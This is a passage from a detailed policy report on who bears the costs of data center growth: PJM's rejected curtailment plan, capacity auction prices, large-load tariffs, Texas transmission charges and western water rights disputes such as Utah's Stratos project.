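PJM's forecast explains why it wanted a stricter rule than Texas has. In its FERC filing, quoted by the American Public Power Association, PJM attributed to data centers 30 GW of the 32 GW of demand growth it expected between 2024 and 2030. Its capacity auction had also bought less supply than the region needed. In a shortage, households that had barely changed their use would share the blackouts with the new data centers.

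PJM could tell a utility to reduce demand, but it couldn't order a particular data center to switch off, and it first had to work around that limit. In a May presentation, PJM (2026) repeated its board's statement that it "does not have authority to direct individual retail loads to curtail demand".

On August 13, PJM filed a plan called Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would have started with a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. From June 2027, registered customers without their own supply could have lost power in a shortage. In a July summary, PJM (2026) said these customers could either cut their demand or switch to backup generators.

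A data center could stay out of the program by bringing new supply, or by getting credit for power bought through PJM's planned backstop purchase. PJM (2026) measured new supply in "unforced capacity", which discounts a power plant's output for the times it is likely to be unavailable. If PJM credited a gas plant with 80% of its full output, a 500 MW data center would need 625 MW of gas plants to be fully covered. The plan applied to the uncovered part of a site's demand, so if this data center covered only 300 MW, the other 200 MW would still be subject to cuts.

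PJM would have divided the cuts among its zones in proportion to their uncovered demand. If PJM needed to cut 900 MW, a zone with 2,000 MW of uncovered demand would cut 600 MW and a zone with 1,000 MW would cut 300 MW. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* reports that states and local utilities would then have decided how to divide the cuts among individual customers.

PJM would have reduced uncovered large loads before using its existing pre-emergency demand response, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. A new data center would therefore have lost grid power before a factory already being paid to cut back, and well before a neighborhood. E&E News reports that PJM also proposed paying the data centers for these reductions.

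According to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), the plan would also have stopped PJM from buying capacity for uncovered large loads, beginning with the auction for 2029/30, so other customers would not have had to help pay for power plants to serve them. In return, the data centers would have had to accept that the region was not planning to supply them in the hours when power was scarcest.

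### Why FERC said no

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected both the interim service and the rules on bringing new supply (docket ER26-3515-000), as Howland reports. Its two objections concerned state jurisdiction and discrimination.

The first objection is based on how the Federal Power Act divides authority. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), an extract from The Hill, quotes the commissioners saying that the law "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale'", most notably retail sales. PJM tried to respect this by assigning cuts to zones and letting states and utilities choose which customers to cut. But the plan still singled out a class of retail customers and set the conditions under which they could lose service.

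The Federal Power Act also forbids undue discrimination, which means treating similar customers differently without a good enough reason. PJM's plan was open to that complaint because a data center that opened in 2028 would have to cut back in a shortage while an identical one next door that opened in 2024 kept running. A new factory using more than 50 MW would face the same rule as a data center, even if it employed hundreds of local people.

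PJM argued that newcomers should be treated differently because they were causing the shortage. Existing customers had been there when the region had enough supply, and a data center could avoid the cuts by bringing new supply. PJM also argued that the plan would reduce the risk of outages for households. The arithmetic in the 3 GW example supports this, provided the data centers actually shut down.

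But the rule could also have made shortages more common. If PJM had stopped buying capacity for uncovered data centers, and those data centers had found occasional cuts cheaper than new power plants, the region would have added demand without enough supply to meet it. PJM might then have needed the cuts all summer instead of on a few hot evenings, and households would have depended on the cuts working every time.

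FERC's legal reasoning is fairly convincing, but the result is bad for households in the short run. Any state in PJM's territory can try to write its own rule for cutting power to retail customers, but a state with few data centers can't protect its residents very well by regulating only its own. If Virginia left its data centers running in a regional shortage, households in New Jersey could lose power to keep the grid stable. A state that acted alone might also worry about driving new data centers to its neighbors.

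Texas avoids most of this problem because the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) can set the terms for a retail customer and for the grid operator in the same case, as it did for the Goodnight wind farm.

### Federal emergency orders and backup generators

The federal government could already do some of what PJM wanted, but only temporarily. During an emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last no more than 90 days unless the secretary renews it.

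On May 18, 2026, the Department of Energy used this power to let PJM curtail data centers and other large loads with backup generation, according to Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026). PJM could do so during hot weather as a last resort before rolling blackouts. Because the order applied based on whether a site had backup power, it could cover older data centers that Senate Bill 6 and PJM's own plan did not cover.

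The secretary's action can be reconciled with FERC's October decision because the two involved different powers. The secretary was responding to an emergency for a limited time, while PJM was asking for a standing rule about which customers would lose service in future shortages.

Data centers can move a lot of demand to their own generators. During the July 22 disturbance, data centers in PJM moved nearly 3.9 GW within moments, though nobody had asked them to. In the 6 GW shortage example, a planned transfer of that size would leave 2.1 GW for everyone else to cut, and about 350,000 homes would lose power at one time instead of 960,000.

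The generators have limits, however. Many sites keep only enough diesel for a day or two, and trucks may have trouble reaching them in an ice storm. The generators also pollute the air nearby. In a place like Loudoun County, where data centers are clustered together and often close to houses, residents who keep their power may breathe diesel exhaust from dozens of sites at once.

An emergency order is also weak protection because it depends on the secretary's discretion. Residents can't know in June whether the government will issue one in August, or which data centers it will cover. A utility can't install the right switches and practice using them if it learns about the order on the day of the heat wave.

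### How much data centers could cut without shutting down

There would be fewer emergencies if data centers routinely used less power in the busiest hours. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, uses hourly demand data from 22 large US power systems to estimate how much constant new demand each could add without exceeding its past seasonal peaks, if the new users cut back when necessary.

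"Rethinking Load Growth" found room for 76 GW of new demand nationally if the new users gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could use in a year. That rose to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. By comparison, US data centers drew an average of about 22 GW in 2024.

In the Duke estimate, the 0.25% cut would fall across about 85 hours a year on average rather than in a one-day shutdown, and users would usually cut only part of their demand. A 100 MW data center running constantly uses 876,000 MWh a year, and 0.25% of that is 2,190 MWh. Spread over 85 hours, that is a cut of about 26 MW, so the other 74 MW could keep running.

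Some evidence suggests that data centers can temporarily cut their power use with software alone. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI processors by 25% for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. The software slowed or paused jobs that could wait, such as training, and protected the ones that couldn't. The researchers reported that the cluster still met its performance requirements.

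The Phoenix cut was close to the average cut in the Duke estimate, but the cluster used only a few hundred kilowatts at most, about as much as a few hundred homes. A 500 MW site with many tenants would be harder to manage, and a company that had promised customers fast chatbot answers might have few jobs it could pause on a busy weekday afternoon.

The 76 GW figure is also optimistic because Norris and colleagues did not model whether transmission lines could carry the power to each new site. They assumed, too, that each region could safely meet its past peak demand again. PJM can't assume that now that its auction fell short.

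Even so, the estimate is useful because it separates preventing shortages from responding to them, which people often confuse. Cutting a quarter of a data center's demand for 85 hours a year can make shortages rarer. Once a shortage has begun, the grid operator may need the whole site off within 30 minutes, as Texas requires at the Goodnight wind farm. The Phoenix test did not try such a shutdown, and it was too short to show how a data center would cope with a freeze like the one in 2021, when Texas was short of power for days.

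## Deciding who pays for added power supply

Blackout rules matter for a few hours in a bad year, but households pay for electricity every month. Where no rule sets priority, power goes to whoever can pay more, without anyone deciding who needs it most. Suppose power becomes $100 per megawatt-hour more expensive. A home with the average draw EPRI uses, 1.25 kW, would pay about $91 more a month, and the family might turn down the heat. A data center that earns $1,000 from the computing it does with each megawatt-hour would spend another tenth of its revenue on power and probably carry on as before.

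Households don't usually see these changes right away, because state regulators approve most of their rates in advance. Regulators sort customers into classes, such as residential and industrial, and try to charge each class for the costs it causes. That is fairly easy when a wire serves one data center, but much harder when a data center makes power more expensive for everyone else.

### How a data center raises other people's bills

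The capacity auction has the largest effect in PJM's region. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every seller in an area the same price, set by the most expensive supply needed.

Suppose power plant owners offer 100,000 MW of capacity for $100 per megawatt-day or less, and the next plant's owner charges $300. If customers need exactly 100,000 MW, capacity costs $10 million a day. A new data center that needs 1,000 MW raises the price to $300 for everyone, and the total rises to $30.3 million a day. The data center pays only $300,000 of that, while the other customers' bill for the same capacity rises from $10 million to $30 million.

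Real prices rarely jump that suddenly, and a high price is supposed to attract new power plants that bring it down. So far it has attracted few. In July 2026 PJM (2026) announced that it had bought 138,318 MW for the year beginning June 2028, which left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The price reached the maximum of $325 per megawatt-day, for a total of $16.4 billion. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied 525 MW. At $325, they would earn about $62 million a year, less than 0.5% of the $16.4 billion.

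The rest isn't necessarily wasted, since the payments can persuade the owner of an old plant to keep it open. But they have not yet added much supply. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes this to uncertainty about data center growth and about PJM's rules, which it is considering changing. Few investors want to build a plant that will run for 30 years when they don't know how the market will pay for it five years from now.

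A home that draws 3 kW when the region's demand peaks needs 0.003 MW of capacity. At $325 per megawatt-day, that costs 0.003 × 325 × 365, or about $356 a year. The table applies the same calculation to the auction prices in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, before PJM's adjustments for reserves.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost for a 3 kW home |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $32 |
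| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $356 |

The increase since 2024/25 is $324 a year, or $27 a month. Some households will pay less because their utility owns power plants or has long-term contracts, which protect it from the auction price. This calculation is fairly consistent with PJM's estimate for an earlier auction. S&P Global (2025) reported that PJM expected the July 2025 results to raise bills by 1.5% to 5%. In the table, that auction added about $65 a year, or 3.6% of an $1,800 annual bill.

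### What the price cap hides

Bills would have risen much further without the cap, which began with an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM officials said in New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* that the price in the latest auction would have reached $554.72 across the region and $776.69 around Chicago. The 3 kW home would have paid about $607 a year, or $850 near Chicago. According to Utility Dive, PJM's market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions.

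FERC accepted an extension of the cap in April 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains that the extension is temporary and gives PJM time to redesign the market. But a cap can discourage the new supply that would make it unnecessary, as PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) acknowledges.

Households therefore bear part of the shortage as a higher risk of blackouts instead of higher bills. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7% in 2028/29, so the auction shortfall doesn't make blackouts certain, but it does make a heat wave or the loss of a few large plants more likely to cause them. Nobody has asked families which they would prefer, though many would probably accept a somewhat higher chance of losing power to avoid paying an extra $251 a year.

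### How much of the increase data centers caused

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's cost, or 38%, to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). For the last four auctions combined, he attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost, or 46%, to them.

The monitor compares what the auction cost with what it would have cost if PJM had left data centers out of the demand forecast. Data centers will pay part of the $6.3 billion difference themselves, so other customers are not subsidizing them by the full amount. The comparison is also hard to verify, because if PJM had never expected the data centers, lower prices might have led some old plants to close, which would have pushed prices partway back up.

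The same monitor found that data center load made up 9% of PJM's wholesale power costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Those costs, which include energy and transmission as well as capacity, rose 46% to $56.7 billion. The 9% is consistent with the much larger 38%, which covers a single auction for power in 2028 rather than all wholesale costs in 2026. Quoting the 38% as the data center share of a household's whole bill would overstate that share considerably.

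### Lines, substations and customers who leave

A data center can raise or lower what other customers pay for the grid itself. Suppose a utility has 1 million homes that together draw 3,000 MW at the peak, and other customers who draw another 3,000 MW. Its transmission network costs $600 million a year, which the utility divides among customers according to their peak demand, so each home pays $300 a year. Now suppose a 500 MW data center connects to the grid.

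If the data center needs $300 million of new lines, and these cost $36 million a year to finance and maintain, the network's annual cost rises to $636 million. The data center pays one-thirteenth of that, about $49 million. This is more than the new lines cost each year, so each home's share falls to about $294.

If the lines cost $1 billion instead, or $120 million a year, the data center's share is only about $55 million and each home pays $332. The data center pays the same rate as everyone else in both cases, so equal rates alone don't prevent a cost shift.

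Customers of other utilities may also pay. Climate Solutions Law (2026) describes PJM's mixed method for dividing the cost of transmission built for reliability. For large regional lines, PJM has generally spread half the cost across the whole region in proportion to peak demand and charged the other half to the areas that use the line. A family in Maryland can therefore help pay for a line that PJM needs mainly because of data centers in Virginia.

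Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June 2026 order on large loads failed to address who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). Data centers next to power plants create a related problem because they may buy very little transmission service. FERC Commissioner Judy Chang warned that other customers could end up covering these data centers' share of the costs, according to *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026).

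A utility normally charges a data center for equipment that nobody else uses, such as the last stretch of line to its gate. Disputes are usually about the equipment just beyond that, such as a new substation. If the utility classes the substation as part of the shared network, all the utility's customers pay for it, even if it would not have been built without the data center. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed more than $4 billion of such connection costs to customers in one year.

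Households fare worst if the data center leaves. A utility may take 40 years to recover the cost of a line, but an AI company's plans can change in two. If the data center in the example closes after the utility has spent $1 billion, the remaining customers have to cover the whole $720 million a year. Each home's share rises to $360 a year, $60 more than before the data center came, to pay for lines it doesn't need. Regulators call such equipment a stranded asset.

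### What a large-load tariff does, clause by clause

Many states now try to prevent stranded assets with a large-load tariff, a set of rates and contract terms that applies only to very large power users. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus and much of the rest of the state, has one of the best known. It stopped signing contracts with new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because it was running out of transmission capacity. State regulators approved its data center tariff in July 2025 over the objections of data center companies, which argued that it singled them out.

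The most important clause is the minimum payment. A new data center larger than 25 MW has to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less. A company that contracts for 500 MW therefore pays for at least 425 MW, which also makes it expensive to request 500 MW when 300 MW would be enough.

The **term** determines how long the minimum lasts. AEP Ohio's contracts run for up to 12 years, including up to four while the data center grows toward its full demand. That is a long commitment for a technology company, but it is short compared with the life of a power line. If AEP Ohio recovered the cost of a $1 billion line evenly over 40 years, $700 million would remain when a 12-year contract ended. Other customers could have to pay that remainder unless the data center stayed or someone else used the line.

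A company that cancels its project or leaves early pays an **exit fee**. If the minimum payment were $30 million a year and the fee equaled three years of payments, the company would owe $90 million. The fee fully protects other customers only if the utility finds a new user for the equipment within three years.

These promises are worth little if the customer is a shell company with no money, so the utility asks for proof that the data center can pay. Large-load tariffs generally also require **collateral**, such as a bank's letter of credit, from customers whose finances look weak. Like the security deposits in Texas, these requirements are easier for Google to meet than for a small developer.

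Data center requests to AEP Ohio fell from more than 30,000 MW before the tariff to about 13,000 MW afterward. The drop is good evidence that many of the requests were speculative, because a company with a customer and a building site should be able to sign a contract for most of its power. But some of the roughly 17,000 MW that disappeared may have been real projects that developers took to a state with easier terms, in which case the cost moved there too.

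AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own the plants that generate it, so the tariff's minimum payment covers only the cost of the grid, not the power supply. This is a larger gap, because a data center can meet all the tariff's terms and still raise the capacity price for every home in the region.

A utility that owns power plants can go further. Dominion Energy, in Virginia, will introduce a new rate class for customers of 25 MW or more in January 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their contracted generation capacity. If a data center contracted for 500 MW but never used it all, Dominion could still charge it for at least 300 MW of generation capacity. Dominion would have to sell the remaining capacity, up to 200 MW, or recover its cost from someone else.

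In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO has tried from the start to keep the costs of serving large customers separate. Its sister company, NiSource Generation Company, exists to supply power for those customers. FERC approved power purchase agreements between the two companies on November 19, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. The aim is to protect "captive" customers, who can't switch to another utility. If a data center's plans fall through, the company that built the power plant should bear the loss. But if the contracts oblige NIPSCO to keep buying the power, ordinary customers could still be exposed to that loss.

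### The dispute over PJM's backstop purchase

PJM planned its one-time backstop purchase to cover the shortfall from the ordinary auction. In January 2026 the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states had called for an emergency auction of this kind. They agreed that the region needed new power plants faster than the ordinary auction was producing them, but deciding who should pay took much longer.

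PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the original design, in which PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years with new plants at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. Each contract would guarantee the price that the plant's owner asked for. If that price were $500 and the ordinary auction paid $325, customers would pay the $175 difference.

Buying all 6,831 MW at the $555 limit would cost about $573 million a year more than buying it at the auction price of $325. Spread evenly over all auction buyers, that would add roughly $12 a year to the 3 kW home's bill. This is much less than the $324 the auction has already added to that bill, but the extra charge could last for 15 years, and PJM didn't plan to spread it evenly. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the state's customers could face as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026,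 *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

PJM wanted to divide the cost among local areas according to how much each expected its demand to grow between 2026 and 2028. Those shares would stay fixed for the 15 years. If a utility forecast 1,000 MW of data centers and only 400 MW arrived, its area would keep paying for the missing 600 MW.

PJM (2026) let states decide which customers within each area should pay. If neither the state nor the local utility assigned the costs, PJM would charge all customers, including households, according to their peak demand. PJM has no power to set retail rates, so it could hardly have billed the data centers directly. Still, the default was bad for households in any state whose regulators were slow to act.

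FERC accepted most of the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months, partly because of how it divided costs. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30 but postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October the Department of Energy joined the case and urged PJM to make large new users pay for the plants they need. It also wanted PJM to track whether each data center opens, shrinks or gets canceled, so that the customer responsible for the costs pays them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

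PJM filed a new version on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) explains that the new version would divide the cost according to the growth of large loads alone, measured from actual demand in the summer of 2026. New heat pumps in homes would therefore no longer add to an area's share of the cost. PJM also dropped a provision that would have let some city-owned utilities and cooperatives opt out. It would take offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and announce the results on May 10.

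This is an improvement for households, but it has the same weak point. PJM would charge the companies that buy power on customers' behalf, and state rules determine how those companies pass on the cost. A state with a good large-load tariff can charge the data centers, but without one, the company may include the cost in everyone's rates.

Now that utilities have lowered their forecasts, PJM may need to buy only about 630 MW. At the price limit, that would cost about $53 million a year more than at the auction price. The dispute has therefore shifted back to the ordinary auction. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction due in December until it removed data centers from the forecast. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

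### Texas: paying for lines by four moments a year

Texas has no capacity auction, so its main dispute is over transmission. The state divides the cost of its high-voltage lines according to demand during the 15-minute peak in each month from June to September. A large customer that correctly guesses when these peaks will occur and switches off can avoid most of the charge for the year.

If the charge is $70 per kilowatt, a 500 MW data center that runs through all four periods owes $35 million. If it uses its own generators for those four quarter-hours, it owes almost nothing, although it depends on the same lines for the rest of the year. Customers who can't avoid the peak pay more to cover the difference. Few families know when the four periods occur, and fewer can turn off their air conditioning in a Texas August to avoid them.

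The method has some merit, because when utilities built lines mainly to meet the summer peak, a factory that switched off at the peak saved everyone money. That reasoning is weaker for a line that a utility builds to reach a new data center in West Texas, because the line costs the same whether or not the data center pauses for an hour in August.

Senate Bill 6 required the Public Utility Commission of Texas to review the method by the end of 2026. One option is to count more hours, including winter ones, which would make the charge harder to avoid. Another is to set a minimum charge based on the size of the connection. The minimum would protect households better if many new data centers have backup generators, but it would charge a flexible data center almost as much as an inflexible one. Texas would then lose one of its cheapest ways to get data centers to cut back on hot afternoons.

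### What "paying our own way" means

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' demand for power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) describes this Ratepayer Protection Pledge as ensuring that large users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need.

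A company's promise to pay its way can mean that it will pay its own bill or that it will leave other customers no worse off. In the auction example, the 1,000 MW data center pays $300,000 a day for its own capacity and raises everyone else's costs by $20 million. The company could truthfully say it had paid its way, yet other customers would be far worse off. To leave them no worse off, it would have to bring 1,000 MW of new supply at the same time as its new demand, so that the price stayed at $100.

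Bowring told Utility Dive that companies can't keep the pledge under PJM's present rules, because data centers and households buy from the same auction at the same price. He wants large users to contract for their own power plants. PJM would hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Households would keep buying from existing plants, and the price data centers were willing to pay would no longer set the price for everyone.

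A separate auction would address the problem more directly than any tariff. But it would in effect give existing customers first claim on existing plants, and PJM would have to convince FERC that this was fair. FERC rejected parts of PJM's plan to curtail new data centers first, because PJM had not shown that those parts were reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. Plant owners would presumably object, since they now get the higher price for everything they sell. A separate auction would also work only if PJM could stop owners of existing plants from leaving the household auction to sell to data centers for more.

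The White House pledge is also only a promise, so a homeowner can't use it to dispute a bill the way a utility can use a signed contract to sue a data center over a minimum payment. The pledge's main value may be political, because a company that has made the promise publicly will find it harder to oppose a tariff that enforces it.

### Why studies of electricity rates disagree

Data center companies often point out, with good evidence, that rates have fallen in places where demand grew. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states between 2019 and 2024. Average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest. A 10% increase in demand was associated with a reduction of about 0.6 cents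 per kilowatt-hour. This happens because, as in the $300 million example, a new customer takes over a share of existing costs and needs few new lines.

In December 2024, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that data centers were paying their share of costs under the rates then in force. But it estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. Much of the increase would come from building new plants and lines, which cost more than the ones customers are already paying for.

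The two findings are compatible because Wiser and colleagues studied years in which many utilities had capacity to spare, while the Virginia auditors examined what happens when it runs out. In the transmission example, other customers gain if the new lines cost less than $50 million a year and lose if they cost more, so they can go from gaining to losing without any change in the state's rules.

Average rates can also fall without helping households. Suppose homes use half of a state's electricity at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, and industry uses the other half at 8 cents. The average is 12 cents. If data centers then increase total demand by a quarter and pay 8 cents, the average drops to 11.2 cents, even though households still pay 16 cents. A regulator deciding whether to approve a data center should look at the residential rate, preferably with a forecast of the next power plant's cost.

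Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Developers prefer states with cheap power and room on the grid, so demand may have grown in those states because prices were already under control. The market monitor's estimates avoid that problem by changing the forecast for a single auction, but they cover only capacity and only PJM. The monitor's evidence is more relevant to households in PJM, because the region no longer has spare capacity and the auction price has already risen. In a region with surplus plants, the national results are probably a better guide.

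### Households that can't pay

Power prices do the most harm to families who fall behind on their bills. A utility can disconnect them after a few missed payments, even though they are not on any grid operator's list for load shedding, and can leave them without power much longer than a rolling blackout would. The National Energy Assistance Directors Association, which represents the state officials who run energy aid, estimated that utilities disconnected households about 3.5 million times in 2024 and expected about 4 million disconnections in 2025.

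Data centers didn't cause most of those disconnections. Rent, lost jobs, hot summers and the cost of repairing storm damage all contributed, and nobody has isolated AI's share. But an extra $27 a month is enough to put some families behind on their bills, and they are being charged it before the new power plants have started supplying electricity.

Most states limit disconnections in winter, and fewer do so in extreme heat. These limits protect people when losing power is most dangerous, but unpaid bills keep adding up, so a family can keep its heat through February and lose service in April, owing several hundred dollars.

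The main federal program, the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program, has about $4 billion a year and helps around 6 million households, many fewer than qualify. The average is less than $700 per household, so a $324 increase in capacity costs would use up nearly half of it. Congress sets the program's budget, which doesn't rise automatically when PJM's auction prices do.

Some states, including Ohio, offer plans that tie the bill to income. If a family earning $2,000 a month pays 5% of its income for electricity, its bill stays at $100 whether the power costs $120 or $147. This protects the family much better than a one-time grant. But other customers normally cover the difference through a charge on their own bills, so they would pay the extra $27. To make the data center pay it instead, regulators would have to charge large users for a bigger share of the assistance fund.

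## Deciding who may draw water

Electricity mostly goes to whoever can pay for it. Money matters for water too, but who gets it depends much more on state law. In Utah, an investor is trying to take over a ranch's irrigation water for a data center. In Idaho, a data center that starts construction after June 2026 can't evaporate water for cooling unless a public water system supplies it.

### Where the water comes from

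Data centers get 97% of their water from municipal systems, according to *Water & Data Centers* (2026). The other sources matter because a developer can use them when a city refuses to supply water.

| Source | Who has to agree | How households can lose |
|---|---|---|
| City or district utility | The utility, sometimes the city council | The utility commits capacity that new homes would have used |
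| Recycled wastewater | The utility that treats it | Less water flows back to the river for towns downstream |
| New right to a river | A state agency or water court | The river has less to spare for later growth |
| Older right bought from a farm | The seller, then the state | The data center may rank ahead of a city |
| Its own wells | A groundwater agency, if there is one | Nearby wells may run dry |

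Developers often pay for the pipes they need. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to spend $25 million on water and sewer improvements to get about 640,000 gallons of water a day, Han and colleagues report. If nobody else pays, residents may have to through higher rates. Newton County, Georgia, expected upgrades for industrial demand and other growth to raise its water rates by 33% in two years unless it found outside money.

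Cooling data centers with recycled water saves drinking water, and some towns require them to use recycled water or another non-drinking source. Marana, north of Tucson, doesn't let data centers use its drinking water for cooling. But *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* notes that evaporating treated wastewater can complicate water rights if a city used to release that water into a river and the rights depend on the return flow.

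### Water law in the West, the East and Texas

Most western states follow prior appropriation. A person who puts water to a beneficial use, such as irrigation, gets a right with a date, an amount and a purpose. When the river is low, holders of older rights get their full amount before holders of newer ones get any. A right from 1890 therefore takes priority over one from 1920, even if the older right is for watering hay and the newer one supplies a city.

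A family on city water has no right of its own, so its place in line depends on the dates of the city's rights. A data center that applied for a new right today would be last in line, and on many western rivers there is no water left to claim. That makes old farms attractive to buy, because a water right normally keeps its date when it is sold.

The state has to approve the change from farming to cooling, and it generally lets the buyer consume only as much water as the farm did. A farm might withdraw 1,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons), of which its crops consume 600 and the other 400 drain back to the river. A data center that evaporates 75% of its water could withdraw 800 acre-feet, because it would also consume 600. Over a year, the river loses no more than before. But the farm took water only in the growing season, and a data center that runs all year may also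 draw on the winter flow that refills a town's reservoir.

Eastern states mostly started from the rule of reasonable use, which lets anyone who owns land along a river use the water, provided this doesn't unreasonably harm the other owners along it. Earlier users don get priority over later ones. Courts have traditionally favored drinking and washing over industry, but that preference helps a family with a house on the riverbank more than one that gets its water from the city. The riverbank family may also have to sue after the harm is done.

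For that reason, many eastern states now require permits for large withdrawals. Georgia generally requires one above 100,000 gallons a day. A permit protects households better than a lawsuit because the state can check the effect on other users before pumping starts. Permit requirements may still miss data centers that buy water from a city, as in the Potomac basin. Missouri's HB 3364, one of the bills collected in Anderson and Stellato's *Thirst for Data*, would require a permit to withdraw more than 2 million gallons a day, but it exempts public water systems. A data center supplied by a public system would apparently need no permit of its own, though the bill would make very large customers pay their share of the utility's costs.

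Texas applies prior appropriation to its rivers and the rule of capture to its groundwater. The rule of capture lets landowners pump the water beneath their land even if a neighbor's well goes dry, with narrow exceptions such as waste and malice. The Texas Supreme Court adopted it in 1904, in a case about a railroad whose well had dried up a homeowner's. The railroad was pumping about 25,000 gallons a day, and a large data center could pump 40 times as much.

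Local groundwater districts can limit pumping, but some parts of Texas have no district. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that landowners own the groundwater under their land and that a district may have to compensate them if it restricts pumping too severely. State law exempts many small household wells from permits, but the exemption doesn't guarantee that those wells will have water. Governor Abbott's audit covers where data centers will get their water, but it won't change who has the right to pump it.

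### Whether drinking water comes first

Many people assume that drinking water takes priority over every other use in a conflict, and Colorado's constitution seems to give it that priority. Under Article 16, when a stream can't supply everyone, "those using the water for domestic purposes shall have the preference". Farming comes next, ahead of manufacturing. Idaho and Nebraska have similar clauses.

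Colorado's courts have read the clause much more narrowly. In 1891, the Colorado Court of Appeals treated a water right as property, which the government can't take without just compensation, in *Armstrong, Water Commissioner v. Larimer County Ditch Co.* The state's supreme court applied the same principle to a town in *Town of Sterling v. Pawnee Ditch Extension Co.* in 1908. *Colorado Statehood* explains that the town could not use the preference to take water from an earlier user without paying for it.

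The preference can help a city force a sale. If a city needed 600 acre-feet that belonged to a data center, and a court valued the water at $20,000 an acre-foot, the city would owe $12 million. Spread over 5,000 homes, that is $2,400 each, which a small town might not be able to afford.

Some preferences apply only when the state chooses between new applications. Arizona, for instance, ranks domestic and municipal uses first when pending applications compete for the same water. This ranking has little effect on a river that farms, mines and cities claimed a century ago.

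Another problem with relying on these clauses is that they rank uses of water, while a city typically supplies its homes and data centers under the same municipal rights. The law may put the city ahead of a farm without putting the city's households ahead of its data centers.

In Idaho's HB 895, which became law in 2026, the legislature found that data centers' water use conflicts with the local public interest and with conservation. It told the state's water director to consider those findings when a data center applies for a new water right or a transfer. The law also requires that any water new data centers evaporate come from public systems.

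That makes it much harder for a data center to buy a farm's water. But Anderson and Stellato point out that many data centers use city water, which may limit the law's effect. The law could even increase competition with households, because a company that would have bought out a farmer could turn to the city's treatment plant instead. But the city can refuse to supply the company, and residents can vote out the council if it doesn't.

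### A ranch's water in Utah

The largest water-rights dispute of 2026 involves Stratos, a huge data center that the investor Kevin O'Leary wants to build in Box Elder County, Utah. His company withdrew its first applications after widespread opposition. In October it filed another for water that Bar H Ranch has used for irrigation for decades (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary again claims his data center project will send more water*).

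The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026) reports that opponents had filed more than 900 formal protests, at $15 each, by the December 1 deadline. According to the application, "no new water will be consumed" and a pipeline will cut natural losses on the way to the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Earthjustice, a law firm representing several environmental groups, objects that the change would turn a seasonal farm right into a year-round industrial supply. The data center could then consume about 987 acre-feet a year, roughly what 2,900 homes use.

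If the ranch's fields consumed 987 acre-feet a year, the data center could use that much without taking more from the lake. If they consumed only 700, the other 287 would come from the lake or from somebody else's supply. Utah's wildlife agency protested that the application appears to enlarge the water right. The Bear River Canal Company, which holds older rights in the area, also fears that the basin will lose more water.

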